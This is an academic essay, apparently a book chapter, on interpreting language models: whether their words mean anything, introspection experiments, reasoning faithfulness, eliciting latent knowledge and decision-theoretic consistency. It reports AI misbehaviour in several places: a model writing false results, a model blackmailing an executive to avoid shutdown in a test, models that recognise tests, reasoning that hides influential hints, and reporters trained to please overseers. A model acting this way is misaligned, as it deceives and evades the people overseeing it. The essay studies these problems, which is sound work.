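In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) say that existing versions of externalism are too closely tailored to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates a mortgage applicant as high risk. They argue that looking for the meaning of this output in the network's calculations is like studying the threads of a banknote to learn why it is worth money. Kripke's account does not apply directly either, because SmartCredit never took part in a naming ceremony and never intended to use a word as others do.

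Cappelen and Dever look for something in the network's history that plays the same role as the naming. Programmers labelled past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network until its outputs tended to match. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this process connected the outputs to the property of being high risk.

The details leave several candidates for what the outputs mean. Suppose SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. To find the property that best fits its outputs, we need a rule for penalising errors. If SmartCredit gives a probability *p* that a person is high risk, and she is, the penalty is 2(1 − *p*)² under the Brier rule and −log₁₀ *p* under the logarithmic rule. Lowering *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty only from 1.960 to 1.996, but the logarithmic penalty from 2 to 3. Cappelen and Dever describe how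 the best fit could then be *high risk* under the Brier rule, but *bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk* under the logarithmic rule.

They would choose the theory of content that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge, which is a kind of charity towards the interpreter. What the program means then depends on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and what the bank does with the ratings, so the same program could mean different things at two banks. That is acceptable for a tool, just as a red light can mean one thing on a road and another on a coffee machine. It is harder to accept for beliefs, since a change in a bank's lending policy should not by itself change what SmartCredit believes about Lucie.

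Cappelen and Dever apply to names Gareth Evans's idea that a body of information is about its *dominant causal source*. SmartCredit's file on Lucie is about her if most of what matters in it came from her, even if some of it is wrong. One could say the same about "measles", because most of what people have written using the word goes back to cases of measles.

A system can also drift from what it was trained to do. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps revising its own categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, start tracking a different condition that matters more medically, or end up tracking some irrelevant feature of the blood. They think there may be no answer to whether its outputs are still about cancer until people settle on how to use such systems.

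### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words have inherited any meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

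Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Even "Malik is quite tall" could be true if Malik is being compared with other five-year-olds but false if he is being compared with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then generalise the point to every word. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, she may be talking about footwear or, in British English, part of a car. They think it is enough that a thought containing one concept rather than another leads her to speak, even if she doesn't consciously consider the alternatives.

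They give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. The tokens a model processes often don't match meaningful units, and the token for "bat" has the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that it can represent that its numbers stand for words. Developers also train the model to predict tokens. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which trains stop where, whereas the model, they say, has only information about which tokens tend to follow which.

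These reasons are not conclusive. A token starts with the same code in every text, but the activations computed from it also depend on the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. The purpose of training also doesn't settle what a model has learned. Evolution favoured human brains that helped people survive and reproduce, but people can still think about trains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard concerns which internal states lead to the output. In the rhyming experiment with Claude, activations associated with "rabbit" appeared before the model wrote the line ending in that word. This is a reason to investigate whether the model has suitable states rather than assume it doesn't, though it isn't enough to show that the model was thinking about rabbits.

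Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, against externalists, that Kripke himself required speakers to intend to keep a name's existing reference. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, so a word's history alone does not fix its reference. They are right, but the man's intention would normally show in what he goes on to say. He will say that Napoleon eats ants, but not that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A model that keeps these uses of the name apart has at least some of what the intention is supposed to provide.

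They also object to the idea of a dominant causal source. If most of a model's training text about people called Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, the model would seem to refer to the boxer when it gave a different Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the relevant information is the customer's own file, which the bank has just supplied.

A model's words might also get their meaning from how the model reasons with them. If it uses "and" according to the right rules of inference, perhaps it means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the same rules using high and low voltages without making any claims.

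### Why meaningless text would still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view requires them to explain how people learn things from chatbots. They answer that readers supply an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the text. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether the answer concerns the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The person who asked still takes it to be about the animal, because otherwise it would be obviously false and wouldn't help with her question.

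This explains how she gets a claim out of the answer, but not why the claim is true. If ants kept leaving trails that correctly answered questions about animals, our generous interpretation of the trails wouldn't explain why the answers were correct. With a chatbot, part of the explanation must be that it learned from people who used "bat" to write about bats.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that explanation and still deny that the text has linguistic meaning. A tree's rings reliably show its age because of how the tree grew, but they aren't statements about its age. Similarly, the usefulness of a model's output shows that the output carries information, but not that the model's words mean what ours do.

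### Library books and new names

A photocopy of a biography means what the original means, even though the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning and explain how a model's new sentences could have it too.

Copying individual words is not enough to produce a meaningful sentence. Suppose a program picks words at random from its training text and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, because it is a copy of a word that did. But they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the program combined the words by chance.

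A slightly better program takes real sentences and replaces the names. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because it keeps the structure of a sentence a person wrote. According to Lederman and Mahowald, language models preserve a more general feature, which they call *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they had been trained on that instead.

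Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model does not respond to intelligibility itself. They imagine people who write the same texts as we do but mean very different things by them. A model trained on their texts would have the same weights as ours and produce the same output. This argument seems to prove too much. A photocopier in that community would also make the same copies as ours, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The people who wrote the imagined texts can also understand them. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in meaning, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

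New names are a more serious problem for derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. They think this name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, GPT-4 can't have copied the reference from its training text. Their stronger example is a model that draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, because the picture didn't exist before.

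Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways human intentions might matter, but none satisfies them. Trainers' feedback can't be essential, because the two expect models without it to do the task as well. A developer may intend a model's words to refer, but another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user who asked for the name may intend it to refer to whoever the text describes, but a random process could have produced the same request. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to readers the most promising, but it would count too many things as using language. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

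The new names would be easier to explain if GPT-4 had beliefs and intentions, because then it could introduce a name as people do. Lederman and Mahowald regard this as some evidence that models have such attitudes, at least in the undemanding sense that interpretivists give them. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names don't refer to anyone.

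That alternative is more plausible for "Marion Starlight" than they suggest. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If a historian had written the description, we could ask her which man she meant. For GPT-4, we would need evidence beyond the text, such as its answers to further questions or the activations that led to the name. If none of this evidence favoured either man, there would be little reason to say that the name referred to Robespierre.

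### What a shared language leaves open

The case for homophonic translation is much stronger for "measles", because it is not a new name. But even if the externalists are right and the clinical assistant's word means measles, a nurse who reads it can't tell whether the assistant applies it to every rash, so she could still isolate people with eczema.

A speaker can even produce a sentence with a definite meaning without knowing what that meaning is. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but can't tell which kind. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant, though she has no belief about whether it was an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A model might pass on a word from its training text in a similar way.

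Burge's patient is different because he sincerely thought he had arthritis in his thigh. The community's use of the word helped determine what he believed only because he had a belief to express. An automatic announcement that the train to Leeds is late has a clear meaning and can be false, but nobody would say that the loudspeaker believes it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

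## What a model's reports about itself add

Suppose an interpreter is unsure what the clinical assistant means or believes, so she asks it. It answers, "I believe this patient has measles, and by 'measles' I mean measles." This answer is also in English, so she has to decide what it means before she can use it as evidence.

### Asking the model what it means

Someone who thinks the assistant uses "measles" for any rash can reinterpret its answer in the same way. On this reading, the assistant has said that it believes this patient has a rash, and that by "measles" it means any rash. The sentence "By 'measles' I mean measles" would be true whatever the assistant meant by the word, so it can't help us choose between the readings.

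A fuller answer is more useful. If the assistant says that measles is an infection with a particular virus, which a patient can have before any rash appears, an interpreter who takes "measles" to mean any rash must also find new meanings for "infection", "virus" and "before". The assistant's reports about itself also give the interpreter predictions to test. If it says it would withdraw the diagnosis after a negative test for the virus, she can give it a negative result and see whether it does. If it says it is 60 per cent confident, she can compare that with the probabilities it gives in a hundred new conversations.

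So these reports narrow the possible interpretations as other sentences do, by having to fit with everything else. A report may fail to fit, as when the assistant defines measles perfectly but applies the word to every patient with a rash, like a student who has memorised a definition without learning to use it. The interpreter then has to decide whether the definition or the diagnoses are the better guide to what the assistant means by the word, and the definition isn't automatically the better guide just because it is about the assistant's own word.

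### Why we presume that people know what they mean

We usually give special weight to people's reports about their own beliefs. If a woman says she believes it is raining, we may ask how she knows it is raining, but not how she knows she believes it. Philosophers call this *first-person authority*.

In 1984 Davidson offered an explanation of why speakers usually know what they mean better than their listeners do, without relying on an inner sense. Suppose a doctor says "This patient has measles", and she and her listener both know that she holds the sentence true. The listener still has to work out what it means, and might get it wrong. The doctor doesn't have to work this out, and she can't be wrong about her words in general, because they get their meaning from how she regularly uses them in circumstances that others can recognise. If someone used words with no regularity at all, an interpreter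 would find no language there for her to misuse. Davidson concluded that to interpret speakers at all, we have to presume that they mostly know what they mean. The presumption allows for particular mistakes, such as that of Burge's patient, who says he has "arthritis" in his thigh.

The part of this account about meaning applies fairly well to the assistant. If the assistant uses "measles" regularly enough for anyone to interpret it, it doesn't also have to translate its own word. But Davidson had in mind words used in front of things that speaker and listener can both perceive, whereas a text-only model has only descriptions of patients.

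The part that concerns belief carries over much less well. Davidson started with a sentence that the doctor holds true and knows she holds true, and he did not explain how she knows it. That starting point is in doubt for a system that developers have trained to write phrases like "I believe" and "I'm not sure". Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training data include examples of people introspecting, so a model could learn to talk as if it were examining itself without doing so. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's reports depend on anything inside it.

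### Changing the state and asking for a report

We can't answer that question through conversation alone, because a made-up report may read just like a real one. Lindsey therefore changed the activations of several Claude models and checked whether their reports changed too.

He first recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of its activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept *bread*. Next, in a prompt that never mentioned bread, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On some trials, he added the numbers for *bread* to the activations while the model read the question and replied.

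A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model injected with the concept of bread might start writing about bread, then infer from its own text that the concept had been injected. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

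Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected *bread* into its activations for the original sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting *bread* after the answer had no such effect. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the transcript, although Lindsey had planted the intention it reported.

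These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, but they do not test whether we translate those reports correctly. Lindsey labelled each state with the English word he had used to produce it. If a model used "measles" for any rash, the activations he recorded after "Tell me about measles" would represent any rash. If he then injected them and the model reported a thought about "measles", he would mark the answer correct.

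### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Both models could often detect that something had happened but usually could not identify it. At the layer (stage of processing) where injection worked best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of its coherent replies at any layer.

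Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partial access to the concept the researchers had injected, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "trombone" for "trumpet". Correct guesses also tended to come later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly, and that they sometimes name the right concept because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

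Even Qwen's detection of injected thoughts may partly reflect a readiness to say yes. At one setting, an injection led it to agree 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it agreed to either claim, so a readiness to say yes does not seem to fully explain its reports.

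*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the models are detecting. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too, possibly because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But the models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference when the researchers let them answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama tended to choose injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

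An interpreter who takes the English at face value will say that these models had false beliefs about injections. She could instead translate "I detect an injected thought" as something like "something is odd here", which makes many of the same reports true. She again has to choose between attributing an odd belief and an odd meaning, this time for a sentence about the model itself. The results may not apply to Opus 4.1, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test. In another of Lindsey's experiments, that model could often name an injected word while correctly copying out the sentence it was given, so it does not simply confuse injections with text.

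Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is *privileged access*, which requires the report to depend on something about the model's internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be perfectly reliable without meeting the second condition.

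Their second condition matters for whether a model has self-knowledge, but an interpreter doesn't need it to be met. Drivers learn from a fuel gauge even though the gauge has no awareness that it measures fuel. The interpreter does need the first condition to be met, because a report that only reflects the prompt gives her no information about the model beyond what she could have worked out from the prompt.

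Some experiments that seemed to show introspection fail the first condition. In one, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence against facts they had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model represented each of the two competing beliefs, sorted the results into three groups, and showed the model some examples before asking it to predict the group for new cases. Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time about its belief in the true answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", in the numerical form they have before the model processes them in context. It was right 50 per cent of the time. This removes the reason for thinking that Llama had introspected, though it doesn't prove that Llama used the names alone.

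### Predicting one's own answers

Another test of privileged access is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. Lindsey reports that the models predicted themselves better than the other models did. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are. A model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even without introspection, and they found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

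Even if a model has an advantage in predicting its own answers, it might make those predictions by running through the question and seeing what it would say. Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access but not as self-monitoring. An interpreter could still use such predictions, but only as a shortcut, because she could ask the model the question directly.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues offer more promising evidence. They trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually care about. As the researchers acknowledge, the models may have been recalling stored information about themselves rather than observing their own decision process. Such recall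 may still be enough for an interpreter who wants to know about lasting preferences or beliefs.

### States that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal states that a model is able to report, whether or not anyone asks about them.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later on. It averages the derivative ∂*h*-final/∂*h* over many positions in a thousand texts, where *h* is the activations at layer ℓ and *h*-final is those at the last layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. For each token, the result identifies a pattern of activations that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token. The researchers can then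 read the patterns that are strongly active at a given moment as a list of words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When the researchers replaced the "soccer" pattern with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, Claude answered "rugby". This shows that the pattern influences the report. But the method selects patterns because they make the model more likely to produce certain words, so adding the "rugby" pattern is expected to make "rugby" a more likely answer.

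Other experiments are more convincing because the altered word is not the answer. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" along the way. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude therefore seems to use the same states for reporting and reasoning, as it should if its reports are to reveal its beliefs.

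Anthropic estimates, though, that they make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In another test, Claude read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced its internal "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. An interpreter who relied on its reports would conclude that Claude believed the passage was French, while one who relied on the continuation would conclude that it believed the passage was Spanish. It may be best to say that the intervention split a state that normally guides both the reports and the continuation.

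The list of words also needs interpreting. While Claude Opus 4.6 typed false results into a file, the lens showed "manipulation". The word could be part of a plan to manipulate the results or of a judgement that the task called for manipulation. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to establish what a system believes or wants, as Chalmers argued about *kill* and *humans*. The lens also labels each pattern with an English token, so an interpreter who doubts that "measles" means measles in the model's answers can doubt the label too.

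### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is *faithful* if the considerations it gives are the ones that produced the answer. It has some influence, because the model takes it as input when producing the answer, but it could leave out an important consideration.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases where adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but comparing answers with and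 without a hint can reveal an omission that someone reading only the reasoning would miss.

The Jacobian lens revealed a similar gap in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model played an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model never resorted to blackmail, but it sometimes did when researchers suppressed the patterns for those words. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. This is not conclusive, because suppressing the patterns could also have disrupted other things. But an interpreter who credited the model with a principled objection to blackmail would need to rule out that it behaved well because it recognised the test.

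Unfaithful reasoning isn't always dishonest. People sometimes invent plausible reasons for what they have done and sincerely believe them. A model might write that it diagnosed measles because of the fever, when the deciding factor was a remark by the referring doctor. The model may have no access to that cause. In that case, an auditor should distrust its explanation but not conclude that it is lying about the patient.

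### Why training for honest reports is difficult

Developers could try to solve the problem by training a model to report its beliefs. Suppose a doctor marks the clinical assistant's answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that she marks correct. An honest reporter would learn to give its own best judgement of the patient, but another system could learn to give the answer the doctor would reach. The two could answer differently about the patient with early measles in the table, because his notes contain signs that the assistant understands but the doctor would miss.

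| Patient | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts the doctor | Answer the doctor marks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles with a typical rash | Measles | Measles | Measles |
| Heat rash | Not measles | Not measles | Not measles |
| Early measles | Measles | Not measles | Not measles |

If training includes only patients like the first two, both systems get full marks. Adding patients like the third makes things worse, because the honest reporter then loses marks. Asking the system whether it is honest would not help, since a system that predicts the doctor would give whatever answer she would accept.

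Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this problem as a theorem. They represent the world as variables that cause one another, such as the patient's disease and his temperature, and the system's beliefs as its own model of those causes. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it gives the value the system considers most probable. If the assistant's credences after reading the notes are 0.5 for measles, 0.3 for rubella and 0.2 for a heat rash, "measles" is the honest answer even if the patient has rubella.

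The theorem assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. It also assumes that the system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes. A *robustly capable* system does as well as possible at its goal in every situation under consideration. Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are also the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to produce honesty.

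They then prove two results. First, if the person marking the answers makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will be dishonest, because predicting those mistakes earns more marks. The second result covers a doctor who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The goal of giving the true answer and the goal of matching the doctor then favour exactly the same behaviour throughout training. A system that always tries to match the doctor therefore does as well as possible at giving true answers until it meets a case the doctor would get wrong. If training is *indifferent* between robustly capable systems, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them, it may produce this one.

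The title overstates the result. The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest system, not that it can't produce one or that a dishonest one is likely. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real training might favour one reporter because it is easier to learn about diseases than about both diseases and a doctor's blind spots. It could also favour the other, since a model trained on medical notes has had a lot of practice at predicting what doctors write. The theorem also does not cover training that uses a model's internal states as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring.

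This is a case of underdetermination, because they assume that the system has definite beliefs and that the questions have definite meanings. Good answers in training would therefore not show that a system was reporting what it believed, even if every problem of translation were solved. Without that assumption, an interpreter has two options when the second reporter says of the man with early measles, "This patient does not have measles". She can take it to be lying, or she can take it to mean "The doctor would conclude that this patient does not have measles", which is true and which the system believes. An externalist would reject the second reading because the words are English and have their English meanings. But someone who wants to predict what the system will say next could use either reading.

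## What a model's choices add

An interpreter who doubts the clinical assistant's reports can look at what it does instead. If the hospital lets it decide which patients to isolate, and it isolates people with early measles and sends home people with heat rashes, that counts against the any-rash reading. She can see this without translating the word "measles". She still has to assume something about what the assistant wants, because an assistant that wanted measles to spread would do the reverse.

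Even if an interpreter knows that a model aims to prevent infections, she can't infer from its choices how confident it is in a diagnosis unless she also knows how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

### One choice, two credences

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.2 that Mr Hall has measles. Sending him home would mean a loss of 8 if he has it, because he would infect other people. Isolating him would mean a loss of 1 if he doesn't have it. The other outcomes involve no loss. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for sending him home and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for isolating him, so the assistant isolates him.

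A second interpreter thinks the assistant is more suspicious of measles and less worried about missing a case. Her figures predict the same choice.

| | Cautious assistant | Suspicious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that Mr Hall has measles | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from sending home a patient with measles | 8 | 3.2 |
| Loss from isolating a patient without it | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss of sending him home | 1.6 | 1.6 |
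| Expected loss of isolating him | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An interpreter can do the same with any choice. Let *P*(*s*) be the agent's credence in a state *s*, such as Mr Hall's having measles, and let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the loss from act *a* in that state. The expected loss of *a* is the sum of *P*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*) over all the states. If the interpreter replaces *P* with any other credences *Q* that rule out the same states, and multiplies each loss by *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*), every term in the sum stays the same. So choices fix at most the product of probability and utility in each state, and an interpreter can divide that product between belief and desire in many ways.

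New evidence doesn't help us choose between the interpretations, even if both interpreters agree about what it shows. Suppose a test is positive for 80 per cent of people with measles and 20 per cent of people without it. After a positive result, the cautious assistant's credence rises to 0.5 and the suspicious assistant's to 0.8. Sending Mr Hall home now has an expected loss of 4 for the cautious assistant and 2.56 for the suspicious one, while isolating him has an expected loss of 0.5 and 0.32 respectively. For both assistants, sending him home is eight times as bad as isolating him. After a negative result it is half as bad, and both send him home. Evidence multiplies the product of credence and loss for each state by the same factor on both interpretations, apart from a rescaling that affects every act equally.

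Charity is less useful here than it was against the twisted interpretation of Sally, because neither assistant is strange. A hospital might reasonably think a missed case eight times as bad as a needless isolation, or only twice as bad. An interpreter could argue that the assistant ought to have a credence of 0.2 because the notes support it, but she may be trying to find out whether the assistant judges the notes as it should.

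### The assumption in Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that seems to solve this problem. As the computer scientist Bryan Wilder summarises it, an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if she were maximising expected utility relative to some probability measure, which we can call her belief. The theorem also implies that this measure is unique, provided that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever state is real.

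Suppose we offer a doctor a choice between two bets. One pays $10 if Mr Hall has measles, and the other pays $10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent when 20 of the balls are red, her credence in measles seems to be 0.2. Someone who thinks it is 0.5 can still explain her indifference by saying that money is worth four times as much to her if Mr Hall doesn't have measles. The assumption of state-independence, that money is worth the same to her whether or not he has measles, rules this out.

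Her choices do not establish that assumption. Savage's axioms require her to rank prizes the same way in every state, so she must prefer $10 to $5 whether or not Mr Hall has measles. But her ranking would be the same even if every prize were worth four times as much to her in one state as in the other. The assumption is very plausible for a small sum of money and a stranger's illness. It can't be applied to the losses in the table, because the hospital can send a case of measles home only if the patient has measles. The interpreter needs a prize that is possible in either state, and it is hard to say what would count as a prize for a language model.

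### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, then ask it for a decision in a separate conversation. They test whether the answers could come from a single rational agent with some set of utilities, so they don't have to assume that the model values any particular prize.

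The study used four diagnosis tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. For each task, the researchers drew 200 cases and repeated them five times.

The main condition in Yamin and colleagues' work is that once we know the probability a model stated, learning whether the patient has the disease should not help us predict its decision. In symbols, the decision *A* is independent of the true state θ given the stated probability *p*. Suppose the assistant gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of measles but diagnoses it mostly in those who turn out to have it. Then it is using information that the 0.3 leaves out, so 0.3 can't be the credence behind its decisions. Yamin and colleagues prove the condition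 for agents whose decisions include random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to the patient. The proof also covers agents who overweight or underweight probabilities, as people often do.

All 16 combinations of model and task violated the condition, though often not by much. Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1 per cent in some combinations and by almost 23 per cent in the worst, DeepSeek R1 on fever. A rational agent might have some other reason to treat, say, older patients differently. The researchers allowed for that by including all the patient information the model had, and the true diagnosis still improved predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations.

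They also expected a model to choose "yes" over "no" more often as its stated probability rose. Fifteen combinations met this condition, and Llama on diabetes clearly did not. There were more violations in choices that involved deferring, but these are weaker evidence of irrationality because the condition then assumes that adding a third option never changes how often the other two are chosen relative to each other. A sensible agent could violate that assumption.

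Savage's framework also implies that the stakes should not affect a person's credences. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models that their probabilities would be scored in various ways. Three models changed their answers about as much as they did when asked the same question again, while Llama changed its answers more than twice as much. In a 2022 experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, over half the human subjects failed a related test.

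One of these scoring rules makes the stability hard to interpret. It penalised the model by the distance between its stated probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Under this rule, someone with a credence of 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.32 for saying 0.2 but only 0.2 for saying 0, so an agent who cared about the score would exaggerate. The three stable models may have been reporting sincerely or ignoring the rule.

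The last condition concerns probabilities alone. If half of all patients are vaccinated, and the assistant's credence in measles is 0.05 for vaccinated patients and 0.35 for the others, then its credence for a patient whose vaccination status it doesn't know should be the average, 0.2. The models typically missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models that did well on the other conditions were not consistently better at this one.

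### Relabelling the probabilities

Suppose we replaced every probability that a model stated with its square, so that 0.2 became 0.04. The results for the main condition would not change, because patients who shared a stated probability before would still share one. The same is true of any relabelling that gives different probabilities different labels. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues found that recalibrating the stated probabilities left the violations unchanged.

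Squaring the numbers, or relabelling them in any other way that preserves their order, would also leave the model choosing "yes" more often as the number rises, and answers that agreed under different scoring rules would still agree. But squaring would not preserve averages. The average of 0.05 and 0.35 is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, while the squares of 0.05 and 0.35 average 0.0625. So only the averaging condition would rule out the squared numbers, and the models did poorly on that condition even with their own numbers.

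The suspicious-assistant interpretation is harder to rule out. It takes the assistant's actual odds for measles to be four times the odds it states, so a stated 0.2 is a credence of 0.5. This relabelling also preserves order, and the averages can be correct too if the interpreter reads the assistant's stated 0.5 for vaccination as a credence of about 0.36. But she would still have to read its 0.5 for a coin toss as 0.5. The same numeral would then mean different things on different subjects, which is the kind of complication Evans objected to in the rabbit-part manual.

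The stated probabilities therefore favour the cautious assistant, but only because we take "0.2" at face value. We also have to interpret the decisions in this experiment, since they were written answers to written questions and nobody acted on them.

As with Smolin and Wilder's predictions, the conditions also don't determine what the probabilities are about. An assistant could meet all the conditions even if its 0.2 was its credence in any rash.

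### Working back to what a model wants

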